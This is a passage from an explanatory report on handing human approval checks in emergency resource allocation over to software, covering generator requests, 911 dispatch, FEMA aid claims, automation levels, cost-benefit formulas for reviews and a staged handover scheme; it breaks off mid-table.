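# Automating human checks in emergency resource allocation, stage by stage

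## How emergency resource requests are decided

Emergency resource allocation means deciding who gets what when a disaster or accident creates more need than the people on the spot can meet. The resources include ambulances, fire crews, generators, drinking water and cash, and the people who decide range from a dispatcher to a federal agency with thousands of staff. A request is a demand for a resource, whether from a caller, a household or another agency. An allocation is the decision to assign a particular resource to a particular request.

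Between a request and an allocation, someone nearly always has to agree. A check is a point where a request or an allocation waits until a person approves, changes or refuses it. The waiting is essential. By the time an auditor reads the file six months later, the generator has been used and returned, so even an exacting audit is at most a check on the payment. A check can fail through a wrong release, where an allocation goes through although someone should have refused or changed it, or a wrong block, where someone refuses or delays a sound allocation.

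### A county asks its state for generators

Suppose a storm has cut the power to an American county, and two pumping stations and a nursing home have no working backup. States differ in the details, but the steps that follow come in much the same order. Responders work under the incident command system, a standard arrangement in which one commander directs the response and section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. When field crews need something they don't have, they turn to the county's emergency operations center, where county departments work together, in person or by video call, to find it. Someone there fills in a request form. The standard federal form, the ICS 213RR, has spaces for the quantity, a detailed description, the place and time of delivery, a priority, acceptable substitutes and the requester's name.

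A resource request needs a precise description. A supplier cannot safely fill a request for "three big generators" without knowing the load, the voltage, the fuel, and whether an electrician must come with the machines. Resource typing gives counties and distant lenders a shared national vocabulary for these descriptions. The "kind" of a resource is what it is, and its "type" is a grade of capacity, with Type 1 the highest. A section chief in the county center makes the first check, and signs that the need is real and that the description would bring the right equipment.

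The county's emergency manager must then state that the county has exhausted its local resources or soon will. These resources include its own stock, what it can rent from private firms, and what it can get through mutual aid agreements, under which neighboring jurisdictions lend each other crews and equipment, usually for later repayment. Requiring the statement keeps counties from treating the state as their first supplier. The statement is hard for state staff to verify because they seldom have current information about what a county's rental firms have available.

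At the state's emergency operations center, a reviewer checks that the form is complete, that the sender has the authority to commit the county, and that the nursing home hasn't already sent the same request through the health department. Most of this work is clerical, but a missed duplicate ties up a generator that another county needs, and returning a sound request over one blank field holds up the generator just as refusing it would.

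When requests exceed supply, officials usually rank them by danger to life first, then control of the incident, then property. This order puts a nursing home ahead of a car dealership, but it doesn't settle whether a nursing home in one county should come before a pumping station in another whose failure would leave a town without safe water in two days. The state's operations chief or a panel of agency heads has to make that choice.

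Logistics staff then look for the machines in the state's warehouse, in other counties, among vendors, in other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (a mutual-aid agreement among the states), or at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They check that what they find matches the county's request. Poor data slow this work. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study for the Department of Homeland Security, reports from exercises with practitioners that separate systems leave significant gaps in information sharing and resource allocation. Where a resource has a clear type, software can do the first round of matching. According to *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, FEMA's Deployment Tracking System does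 this for the agency's own staff. Field leaders name a title and a set of skills, and the system identifies the employees who have them.

Before the generator leaves, a finance officer ought to confirm that there is money for rental, fuel, haulage and an operator, and which government must pay. In a fast emergency some of this waits until afterwards, and Florida's procedure allows for that. The Florida Division of Emergency Management (FDEM) tracks deployed resources in a system called DEMES. Under FDEM's training guide, *DEMES* (2025), an agency may mobilize to a mission before it has a resource support agreement, and the system then generates one automatically. Once the agreement is approved, the agency can use it to open a claim for repayment. Part of the cost check can therefore happen after the generator has moved. A refusal at that point costs the lending agency money but no longer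 affects who gets power.

The rest of the Florida chain is mostly record-keeping. The lending agency enters its people and equipment against a mission number, logs hours and machine use each day, attaches receipts, reports any damage and demobilizes. Its financial contact then files the claim, using forms that DEMES has filled in from the logs. The software will not create a claim while anyone on the mission still counts as mobilized, and it lists those people. According to the guide, staff can edit activity logs until the claim is filed, and the logs don't show the edits, which matters to anyone who later uses these records to test an automated system. Once the machine is back in its yard and the state has settled the claim, the state closes the request.

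### An emergency call and a household's claim

In an emergency call, all this happens within a minute or two. A call-taker answers, finds out where the caller is, asks a set of questions and enters a code that sets the priority. An allocator picks a crew from those that are free. A dispatcher sends the crew and tracks it to the scene. In large control rooms, different people do these jobs, while in a small center one person may do all three. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, describes the police version in nearly the same terms (a human answers, enters the information, sets the priority and sends an officer). Ramos also notes that this core model has changed little since the 1980s.

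An emergency call needs no statement of exhausted means and no cost approval, because the city settled those questions when it funded a standing ambulance service. Staff still have to judge the urgency and choose a crew, and they do both without seeing the patient. A dispatcher can partly correct an error by diverting an ambulance already on the road, but a crew on a trivial call is unavailable for a cardiac arrest two streets away.

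A household's claim for disaster aid takes days or weeks. In the American federal program, a household can apply only after the President has declared a disaster that covers its county for individual assistance. It applies online, by telephone or in person. FEMA checks the applicant's identity, whether the damaged home was the main residence and, for repair money, who owns it. It also checks insurance, because the law bars it from paying for a loss that an insurer has covered. An inspector looks at the damage, on site or remotely. FEMA then sends a decision, which the household can appeal, and it may later demand back money it paid in error. Because cash does not run out the way ambulances do, staff mostly check each claim against eligibility rules and seldom rank one family against another. Wrongly blocking a claim harms people who have little to spare while they appeal.

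### What software may do at a check

"Automating a check" can mean several different things. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens describe ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without any human involvement.

| Level | What the software does | The person's part |
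|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 to 4 | Offers every option, a short list, or one recommendation | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation when a fixed time runs out | May veto within that time |
| 7 to 10 | Acts, and informs people always (7), on request (8), at its own discretion (9) or never (10) | None before the action |

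Software at levels 2 to 5 advises. At level 6 it acts unless stopped, and the time allowed for stopping it is a veto period. From level 7 upward it acts alone. For the county's generators the important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. Imagine a state reviewer with sixty requests open who never gets to this one. At level 5 the generator stays in the warehouse, and if the request was sound the result is a wrong block. At level 6 the generator leaves when the time runs out, and if the request was a duplicate the result is a wrong release. The reviewer has done the same thing in both cases, namely nothing. Overload therefore produces opposite errors on either side of the line, and an agency that moves from approval to veto has changed which error it gets when its staff are busy. (Level 5 also guarantees less than it appears to, since a person who approves everything satisfies it.)

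Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens apply the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore have a high level of automation in one function and a low level in another. DEMES fills in claim forms without asking anybody, which is a high level of automation in gathering information, but it doesn't change how the claim is decided. Readers learn very little about who decides if such a system is called "automated" without naming the function.

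### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In American 911 centers, software mostly advises. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)* (2025) describes AI as entering the centers gradually, as a decision-support tool. Intrado (2026), which supplies 911 technology, states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorization. This is a vendor's position, presented alongside a call for "augmented intelligence" over automation, and not a count of what centers do. Ramos, a police chief, writes that a machine dispatcher that sends officers while the caller is still talking is not here yet but is closer than many think.

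The reported share of emergency-communications centers using AI depends on the wording. In December 2026, Carey's *Survey* (2026) reported on a poll of 740 emergency-communications professionals in which 42 percent of centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) attributed its figure to research by APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a company that sells software to the centers. Both articles list call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation as starting points, so they probably describe the same survey, with the larger figure including centers that have only begun to look into AI. Even 42 percent overstates how many centers use AI to allocate resources, because it includes centers that are only evaluating a product, and neither transcription nor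 translation allocates anything. The poll's respondents broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers.

Automation is further along on non-emergency lines. FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reports that 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centers already use this kind of AI. The Salt Lake Valley center, which was preparing its own system, handles about 1.1 million calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency. A chatbot takes the details, then sends the caller information or connects a live person. In testing, it automatically transferred callers to 911 when the situation became an emergency. The chatbot doesn't dispatch ambulances, but for some callers it alone now makes the first judgment of urgency, which call-takers used to make. If it fails to recognize an emergency, help is delayed before any human has heard the call.

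*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, gives the best picture of the market for requests between agencies and for aid to households. Between October 2025 and March 2026, RAND searched for AI products that could support any of 45 emergency-management tasks and found 1,179, from 717 companies. About 53 percent serve response, 36 percent recovery and 12 percent preparedness, and more than 40 percent are general-purpose products not designed for emergencies. Every task has at least nine products, though most cover only a small part of it. The market consistently underserves several areas, including coordination between organizations, which the generator request depends on, and services for survivors, such as the household claim.

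The supply of these products is well ahead of their use. Jensen and colleagues judge that most state, local, tribal and territorial emergency-management offices remain in the earliest stages of adoption, and that adoption is concentrated in larger and richer places. Some of the obstacles are practical. One in five products cannot work without another product, most need continuous internet access, which a disaster can interrupt, and 68 percent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. The study relied almost entirely on public information, gathered largely with language models, and did not observe which products offices use or how well the products perform. Its finding on adoption is therefore less certain than its count of products, but actual adoption is probably not much higher, because few offices have the staff and money to install these systems.

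### Why agencies want to automate

Much of the pressure comes from a shortage of staff. Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of callers wait on hold each year, in part because dispatch centers cannot fill their posts. StateScoop's *Markle Foundation initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management* reports that local emergency-management departments often consist of one or two people, who also write the plans, apply for the grants and run the exercises. In an office that small, the same person may well fill in a generator request and check it.

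The federal staffing shortage is partly a result of policy. GAO found that more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. The agency's workforce fell from an average of 25,134 that year to about 20,968 in April 2026, a drop of roughly a sixth. FEMA was already short-staffed before the cuts. It had a staffing gap of about 35 percent at the start of fiscal year 2022, and only 4 percent of its incident-management workforce was available to deploy in November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. After the Texas floods of July 2025, FEMA had trouble providing call-center support to survivors because it had cut its call-center staff.

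GAO also found that FEMA did not base its 2025 and 2026 workforce cuts, or its plans for further changes, on any analysis of the workforce it needs. Without such an analysis, an agency can hardly know which checks it can still staff, and it may lose some to queues and hurried approvals before anyone has decided that software should take them over. Jeremy Greenberg, a former director of FEMA's Response Operations Division who now advises a program to bring AI to emergency managers, told StateScoop that AI could take on drafting and grant review, "but the decisions still need to be made by people."

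## What a human check adds and what it costs

Several people approve a county's request for a generator before one leaves the warehouse, and each of them may be doing more than one job. The most familiar job is catching errors, such as a form that requests a single-phase generator for a pumping station that runs on three-phase power. A reviewer may also add facts missing from the record, for example after phoning a nursing home and learning that its residents left an hour ago. Reviewers also use discretion when the rules give a poor answer, as when they move a low-ranked apartment building up the list because several tenants depend on home oxygen.

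A human check can be useful even when it changes no decisions. People are less likely to inflate a claim if they expect someone to read it, so review can deter fraud, although logs won't show the fraud it deterred. A signature may also provide the legal authority to spend a county's money. Without that authority, the county may be unable to recover the money it spent on a generator, even if the generator was well chosen. Auditors and courts can also ask the person who signed to explain the decision.

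Deterrence is especially hard to measure. In June 2026 GAO noted that FEMA had struggled to pay quickly for emergency work while limiting fraud, waste and abuse by debris-removal contractors. If reviewers refuse very few such payments, the log of refusals can't show whether they are deterring dishonest contractors or having no effect.

Software can take over one of these jobs and leave another undone. Suppose the state automates its review for blank fields and duplicates. The software may well find both more reliably than a tired reviewer. But the reviewer used to phone the county about a blank field and happened to hear that the access road had flooded, and now nobody makes that call. A person can also do one job and not another. An official who signs sixty forms in an hour gives each one legal force but catches almost no errors. An agency can reasonably keep that signature where the law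 requires it, as long as it doesn't rely on the signature to catch errors.

### Nine years of requests in Hawaii

Bateman (2025), in *Improving the Request for Assistance (RFA) Process*, tracked the outcomes of requests to Hawaii's state emergency operations center, where he has served as operations section chief. The center received 2,151 requests during federally declared major disasters between 2016 and 2024, of which 550 (25.6 percent) were canceled or denied. The rate was 22.8 percent for the 1,251 requests from the COVID-19 pandemic and 28.4 percent for the 524 from the 2023 wildfires. Among the larger events, Hurricane Lane in 2018 had the highest rate, at 48.3 percent (29 of 60 requests).

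Bateman sorted the 550 by reason. The counts below follow from his percentages, and the last row is what remains after subtraction.

| Reason for cancellation or denial | Share of the 550 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or not given | 37% | 204 |
| Problem solved locally | 18% | 99 |
| State unable to support the request | 11% | 61 |
| Bad request | 5% | 28 |
| Too expensive | 2% | 11 |
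| Resubmitted, combined, duplicate, or requester unresponsive | 27% | 149 |

Bateman had expected cost and badly written requests to matter most, but together they accounted for 7 percent. The largest group has no usable explanation, because the state's software lets staff close a request without giving a reason. Many of these entries read only "no longer needed." A senior employee told Bateman that operators sometimes leave out the reason because it is confidential or because a superior made the decision.

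Hawaii's form already requires requesters to state that they have exhausted their own means, but in roughly 99 cases the county later met the need itself, for example with a local resource that the requester had thought was gone. Some of those requesters may have kept looking only because the state was slow to answer. If so, the delay did some good, though it would have done harm wherever nothing turned up. The 11 percent of requests that the state could not support point to a shortage or a mismatch with the state's priorities. They are poor evidence of careful review, since a shortage would have stopped those requests with or without a reviewer.

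These records show that requests often fail for reasons other than a reviewer spotting a mistake, but they don't show how many mistakes reviewers caught. Bateman's total combines withdrawals by the requester with refusals by the state, and the study did not follow the other 1,601 requests to see which should have been stopped. It therefore cannot give a rate of wrong releases or separate wrong blocks from sound refusals. The 28 bad requests are 1.3 percent of everything submitted. If every unexplained case were also a caught error, the figure would be nearly 11 percent, even before adding the duplicates.

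### Putting a value on a check

Whether a range that wide matters depends on what the check costs. For a single request, the net value of a check is

e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·M − w − c

where e is the share of proposed allocations that are wrong and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches. L is the harm of a wrong release. Among the sound proposals, the reviewer blocks a share f, and each such wrong block does harm M. Every request also bears the harm of waiting, w, and the labor of review, c. An agency has to express all the harms and costs in one unit, which is difficult when some are dollars and others are hours without power in a nursing home.

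In this example with invented figures, the reviewer catches half the errors (d = 0.5) and blocks 2 percent of sound proposals (f = 0.02). The assumed losses are 100 units for a wrong release, 40 for a wrong block, 0.5 for the wait and 0.1 for the labor.

| Part of the sum | 4% of proposals wrong | 1% of proposals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| Sound proposals blocked | −0.77 | −0.79 |
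| Delay | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Labor | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Net value per request | +0.63 | −0.89 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. Only the quality of the proposals differs, and the better they are, the less there is for the reviewer to catch, while the costs hardly move. Better software can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one. So can an earlier check, because a second reviewer sees only the errors that the first one missed. (Solved for e, the formula also gives the risk of error above which a request is worth sending to a person.)

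With the rest of the example unchanged, the value of review is just below zero using Hawaii's lower figure for caught errors and above 9 using the higher one. The state's records therefore aren't enough to determine whether its review is worth having, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the missing reasons.

The formula leaves out legal authority and answerability. It also treats e as fixed, although removing a check that deters fraud would probably raise it. And L is an average that a few very large losses can dominate. After Hurricanes Maria and Irma, according to the radio station WTMA, FEMA gave a $156 million contract for 30 million meals to a one-woman firm that delivered 50,000. Catching one such contract would pay for many hours of review. An agency should therefore do this calculation separately for each request class, a group of requests with similar stakes, data and resource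 type.

### How delay grows in a surge

Delay is the drawback of a human check that changes fastest in an emergency. In the standard queueing model for one reviewer who takes requests in the order they arrive, the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) hours. Here λ is the average number of requests that arrive per hour, and μ is the average number the reviewer can complete per hour. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others.

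At 12 reviews an hour, each review takes five minutes on average. If 10 requests arrive an hour, the average request spends 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, in the system. If 11.5 arrive, it spends two hours, so a 15 percent rise in requests quadruples that time. If 15 arrive, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by about three requests an hour until the surge ends or someone comes to help.

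Real centers have several reviewers and take urgent requests first, which protects the nursing home but makes everyone else wait longer. A short surge may also pass before the wait reaches its long-run average. Even so, an office whose staff are busy nearly all the time on an ordinary day has little spare capacity for a surge.

The longer wait reduces the value of the check. If w = 0.5 stands for a 30-minute wait and the harm grows in proportion to time, a two-hour wait makes w = 2. At a 4 percent error rate, the value of the check then falls from +0.63 to −0.87.

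### The $100,000 approval rule

For nearly ten months, the US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, sent much of its spending through a queue of this kind. On June 11, 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem ordered that she personally approve every grant or contract above $100,000. The threshold had been $20 million in May and $25 million before that, according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO). A Washington Post analysis, in The Spokesman-Review's *Internal memos hint at Mullin’s first changes as DHS secretary*, found that about 1 percent of the department's contracts exceeded $25 million and about 31 percent exceeded $100,000, so the lower threshold covered roughly thirty times as many. Because the existing reviews stayed in place, Noem could catch only what contracting officers and FEMA's managers had missed.

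Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee analyzed 1,062 spending requests in an internal tracker that whistleblowers had given them. By September 8, 2025, Noem had approved about 13 percent of the requests, after an average of three weeks. That average excludes requests still waiting, so the typical wait was probably longer. The department disputed the findings and told reporters there were "no systemic delays" (The Fiscal Times, *Noem’s Spending Reviews Have Delayed Disaster Aid*, 2026).

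The most serious allegation concerns the floods of July 4, 2025, in central Texas, which killed 138 people. Cohen and Williams, in *FEMA’s response to Texas flood slowed by Noem’s cost controls*, reported for CNN that FEMA officials had wanted to move search and rescue teams closer before the state asked for them. Noem did not authorize the teams until July 7, more than 72 hours after the flooding began. The tracker also gives July 7 as the date for the funding. It lists a call-center contract that FEMA submitted on July 3 and Noem approved on July 10. GAO blamed staff cuts for survivors' trouble getting through, and this delay adds a second cause.

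The department denied that the rule had slowed the rescue. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, told CNN that Noem had not needed to authorize FEMA's teams at first because the department was using its other search and rescue units, and that Noem approved FEMA's requests as the need arose. CNN pointed to floods in Kentucky and neighboring states earlier that year, before the rule, when FEMA had deployed teams within 12 hours. In the account KEYT carried, a department spokesperson called this "absolute hogwash". The evidence for the dates is good, but the evidence for harm is much weaker, because Texas has large rescue forces of its own and none of these accounts establishes that earlier federal teams would have saved anyone.

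Noem defended the rule as a way to find waste and fraud, and the department claimed in September 2025 that her reviews had saved about $50 million a day. That figure doesn't show how much waste the reviews prevented, because refusing a contract saves money whether or not it was wasteful. POGO also found a jump in contracts priced at $99,999, just under the threshold, which suggests that some offices avoided the review.

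A personal signature should at least make clear who is responsible, but here it did not always do so. Roll Call's *Lawmakers criticize Kristi Noem over delayed FEMA decisions* (2026) reports that Representative Kevin Kiley told Noem a $2.5 million wildfire-prevention grant had been waiting for her signature since the previous June. Noem replied that FEMA must be holding it because she reviewed contracts, not grants, but her own June memo covered both. The rule also hindered an audit. Government Executive (2026) reports that the department's inspector general had asked for FEMA's records of its contacts with survivors, but the contractor shut down the records system in September 2025 because Noem had not acted on the request to renew its funding.

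Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on April 1, 2026, when about $2.2 billion in recovery and mitigation money was waiting for approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). By the end of that month he had released more than $1 billion of the backlog, according to Newsmax's *FEMA Reinstates Staff Who Warned of Disaster Readiness* (2026). A memo to staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another part of the department, restored the $25 million threshold for top-level approval, but it was unclear whether this applied to FEMA.

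### Whether reviewers catch errors

The worked example assumed that a reviewer catches half the wrong proposals. At a 4 percent error rate, the reviewer must catch just over a third of them for the check to break even. When software makes the proposals, the reviewer may catch a smaller share because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, summarizes the older research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. Approving the wrong generator because the software recommended it is an error of commission, and missing a duplicate because the software didn't flag it is an error of omission.

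A randomized trial in emergency dispatch tested software that alerts dispatchers to cardiac arrest, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The Academy group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 percent of cases, and the public did so in 3.9 percent. Those rates are low, perhaps because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, unlike a reviewer who is shown a finished proposal. The study also could not measure errors of omission.

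The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeling data with help from an AI system were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A review screen would likewise make refusing harder than approving if approval took one click but refusal required a written reason. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) cites experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people rejected wrong predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. During a surge, a reviewer who hurries to shorten the queue therefore probably catches fewer errors, but taking longer over each case makes everyone wait.

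The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, much like a reviewer who must approve each proposal.

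The result depended heavily on whether people or the software performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46; when the software did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the software was again right 73 percent of the time, but people scored 81 percent and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. If so, reviewers improve accuracy least where the software outperforms them.

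An agency would need to know whether a person or an automated system is better at the decisions the agency makes, and published comparisons can mislead. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, report that their system was 38.93 percent more accurate than people with experience of disasters at labelling social-media posts and satellite and drone images, for instance by the severity of the damage. The participants did not have to decide where to send resources such as generators.

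Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, but research on generative AI has so far shown the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier sample. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each step. The overall pattern is more believable than the exact numbers, because the earlier, conventional analysis found it too.

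Before either analysis appeared, Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should stop relying on such reviewers. He reads most research as suggesting that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. He also argued that rules requiring oversight then do harm, because they make agencies feel safe adopting flawed systems and reduce the pressure on the vendors and policymakers responsible for them, while reviewers with only nominal control can be blamed. This second argument applies even when reviewers are useful, because a reviewer who catches half the errors still gives false assurance if the agency has planned for nearly all of them to be caught.

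One reply is that the experiments measure too little. They score answers to a set task, and most such scores would not capture the work of a reviewer who phones the nursing home. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, and they warn that laboratory arrangements may not resemble real ones. This reply is a stronger argument for reviewers who add facts or use discretion than for a reviewer who has the same information as the software and clicks approve.

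Another reply is that the evidence is sound but the design of the work is to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem for the organization first and the interface second, and holds that its value depends on the person doing it. Vaccaro and colleagues reach a similar view. They don't conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea, and in the 2026 data the combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. That finding is a correlation, however, and in the 2024 data only three experiments had divided the work in advance, with a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the generator request, software might look for duplicates while a person calls the county about the road.

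Other remedies take time. *Trusting the Tool* lists evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they must decide before seeing it, and that explanations help when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Deciding first gives the agency a second opinion but saves no labor, because the reviewer does the whole job. An agency could do that for a handful of high-stakes requests, but probably not for all sixty in the queue.

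## The stages by which a check can be removed

An agency can hand a check over to software in steps, from a reviewer reading all sixty requests to software releasing them unread, and it can stop at any step. The six stages in the table are a synthesis of published schemes, not an established standard.

| Stage | What enters | Who can stop an allocation | Record | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
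| 1. People decide | Every request in the class | The reviewer | The decision and its reason | Long queues, missing reasons |
| 2. Software runs in shadow | Every request, to both reviewer and software | The reviewer | Both answers, with times | The agency treats every human answer as correct |
| 3. Software recommends, a person approves | Every request, with a recommendation | The reviewer, even by doing nothing | Recommendation, decision, time spent | Approval without reading |
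| 4. Software acts after a veto period | Every request, with a deadline | The reviewer, until time runs out | Notice, who opened it, veto or lapse | Time runs out on unread requests |
| 5. Software acts within operating limits | Every request, but exceptions go to a person | The reviewer, for exceptions only | Data used, limits in force, reason for any referral | A bad request looks ordinary, or exceptions pile up |
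| 6. Software acts on the whole class, people audit afterwards | Every request | Nobody, though a supervisor can halt the class | All decisions, plus audit findings | An error repeats until an audit finds it |

Most of the sequence follows the ten levels of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to one that Sheridan and Verplank made for undersea teleoperation. The column on who can stop an allocation draws more on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which defines each level by what the user can still do, from an operator who directs every action to an observer with an off switch. The shadow stage comes from *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for satellite mapping in crises. The operating limits come from the standard for self-driving vehicles, as adapted in *Agentic Architecture of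 Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), in which a system acts alone inside a defined domain and passes everything else to people.

In shadow running, the software receives each live request when the reviewer does, and its answer goes only into a log. The reviewer must not see that answer, or the log will partly measure the software's influence on the reviewer. A disagreement doesn't show which decision was wrong. If the software would have sent a nursing home a generator that the reviewer refused, the reviewer may have made a mistake, or may have learned by phone that the home was empty. Shadow running also can't show how counties will write their requests once they know that software decides.

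At stage 3 the main danger is automation bias. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, therefore requires approvers to form a view before they see the machine's recommendation. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless approvals". Logging the time spent on each approval at least lets a supervisor see when someone has approved sixty requests in an hour.

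At stage 4, if sixty requests arrive together, each with a ten-minute veto period, a reviewer who needs five minutes per request will read two, and the other fifty-eight will go through unread. Some schemes have no veto period. In *ARYA* (2026), a proposed AI architecture, the "Auto with Notify" level has the system act and inform a person, so a truck may have left by the time the person knows. Veto periods suit household payments, where one more day may matter little. They are nearly useless for ambulances, because a one-minute veto period delays help to every patient by a minute, so dispatch would have to go straight from stage 3 to stage 5.

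Ramos expects dispatchers to have a role much like stage 5, supervising systems and stepping in when a situation is complex or high-risk. This works only if there are enough dispatchers. If 200 requests arrive an hour and 10 percent are exceptions, two reviewers who each handle 12 an hour can keep up. If a storm doubles both the number of requests and the share that are exceptions, 80 requests an hour need a person, and the center needs seven reviewers. The AAM/5C model makes the capacity to absorb referrals a condition of this level.

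Audits at stage 6 easily miss rare errors. If 50 of 10,000 releases in a year are wrong, a random audit of 100 has about a 61 percent chance of finding none of them. Few classes should reach this stage. *Trust Before Autonomy* reserves its highest level for low-consequence tasks such as screening satellite images for cloud.

### One check and one request class at a time

Saying that an agency has "reached stage 5" conveys very little, because one request can go through several checks that are at different stages. Software might look for duplicates in a county's request with nobody watching, while a panel of officials still decides whether the county's pumping station comes before another county's nursing home. The harms and error rates in the net-value formula also differ from class to class, so the agency can't base a decision for all its work on a single figure.

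Other fields divide the work in a similar way. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers in which the operator chooses, for each class of scenario, whether the system suggests an action, acts after approval or acts automatically. It can act automatically only when the step is reversible and someone has authorized it in advance. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an AI agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill and cannot raise that level itself. Each increase requires evidence of competence in that skill and a recorded human authorization.

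Deciding how finely to divide requests is harder. A class such as "generators" is too broad because it groups a nursing home's backup power with a spare machine for a parking lot, and a good average could hide dangerous errors on nursing home requests. But narrow classes may contain too little data. Hawaii's 2,151 requests over nine years, divided evenly among 50 classes, would leave about 43 in each. An agency might pool records with other states or accept that people will keep checking many of its rarer requests.

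### Which checks to hand over first

Six criteria help to rank the classes. Bottled water from a full warehouse and the last available helicopter are near opposite ends of the scale on nearly all of them.

| Criterion | Bottled water, full warehouse | Last available helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The next truck can correct the amount | Nobody can recover the lost flying time |
| Severity | Waste, or a shelter short for some hours | Someone may die |
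| Time available | Usually hours | Often minutes |
| Data quality | Stock counts and shelter headcounts | Radio reports and changing weather |
| Scarcity | One shelter's water takes nothing from another | Each mission rules out another |
| Rule | Settled: an amount per person per day | Contested: officials disagree about whom to fly for |

The harm from a wrong release, L, is far larger when resources are scarce. Sending too much water from a full warehouse wastes a truck journey, but when only one helicopter is left, the harm of sending it to the wrong place includes whatever happens to the people it could have reached.

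When time is short, waiting for a reviewer does more harm, which favors automation, but there is also no chance to reverse a mistake, which favors keeping the reviewer. The case for automating ambulance allocation can be strong, even though errors are severe, if the data are good and the rule is settled. Helicopter requests usually meet neither condition.

Disagreement over the allocation rule should probably outweigh the other five criteria. Suppose one official would use a helicopter to lift two people from a roof, and another would use it to fly dialysis patients out of a cut-off town. Without an agreed answer, nobody can say whether a given choice was wrong, so the agency cannot measure or reduce the software's error rate. Software can still lay out the options at stage 3, but moving further would settle a public dispute by default in favor of the developer's ranking.

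A class can also change during a single disaster. By the third day the water warehouse may be nearly empty, and a delivery to one shelter then means less water for another. The agency can allow for this by writing the stock level into the operating limits. For example, software might release water on its own while the warehouse is more than 40 percent full, and otherwise treat every request as an exception.

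### When to refer a case to a person

At stage 5 the operating limits catch requests that are visibly unusual, such as one for too many machines. The software can also estimate how likely each proposed allocation is to be wrong. Call that estimate p. A review prevents an expected harm of p·d·L, and it costs (1 − p)·f·M in sound requests blocked, plus the wait w and the labor c. The benefit exceeds the cost when

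p > (f·M + w + c)/(d·L + f·M)

With the numbers from the earlier worked example, the threshold is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1)/(50 + 0.8), or about 2.8 percent. The software should therefore refer a case with a 5 percent chance of being wrong and release one with a 1 percent chance. The threshold depends heavily on the inputs, as changing them in the same invented example shows.

| Change to the example | Refer when the chance of error exceeds |
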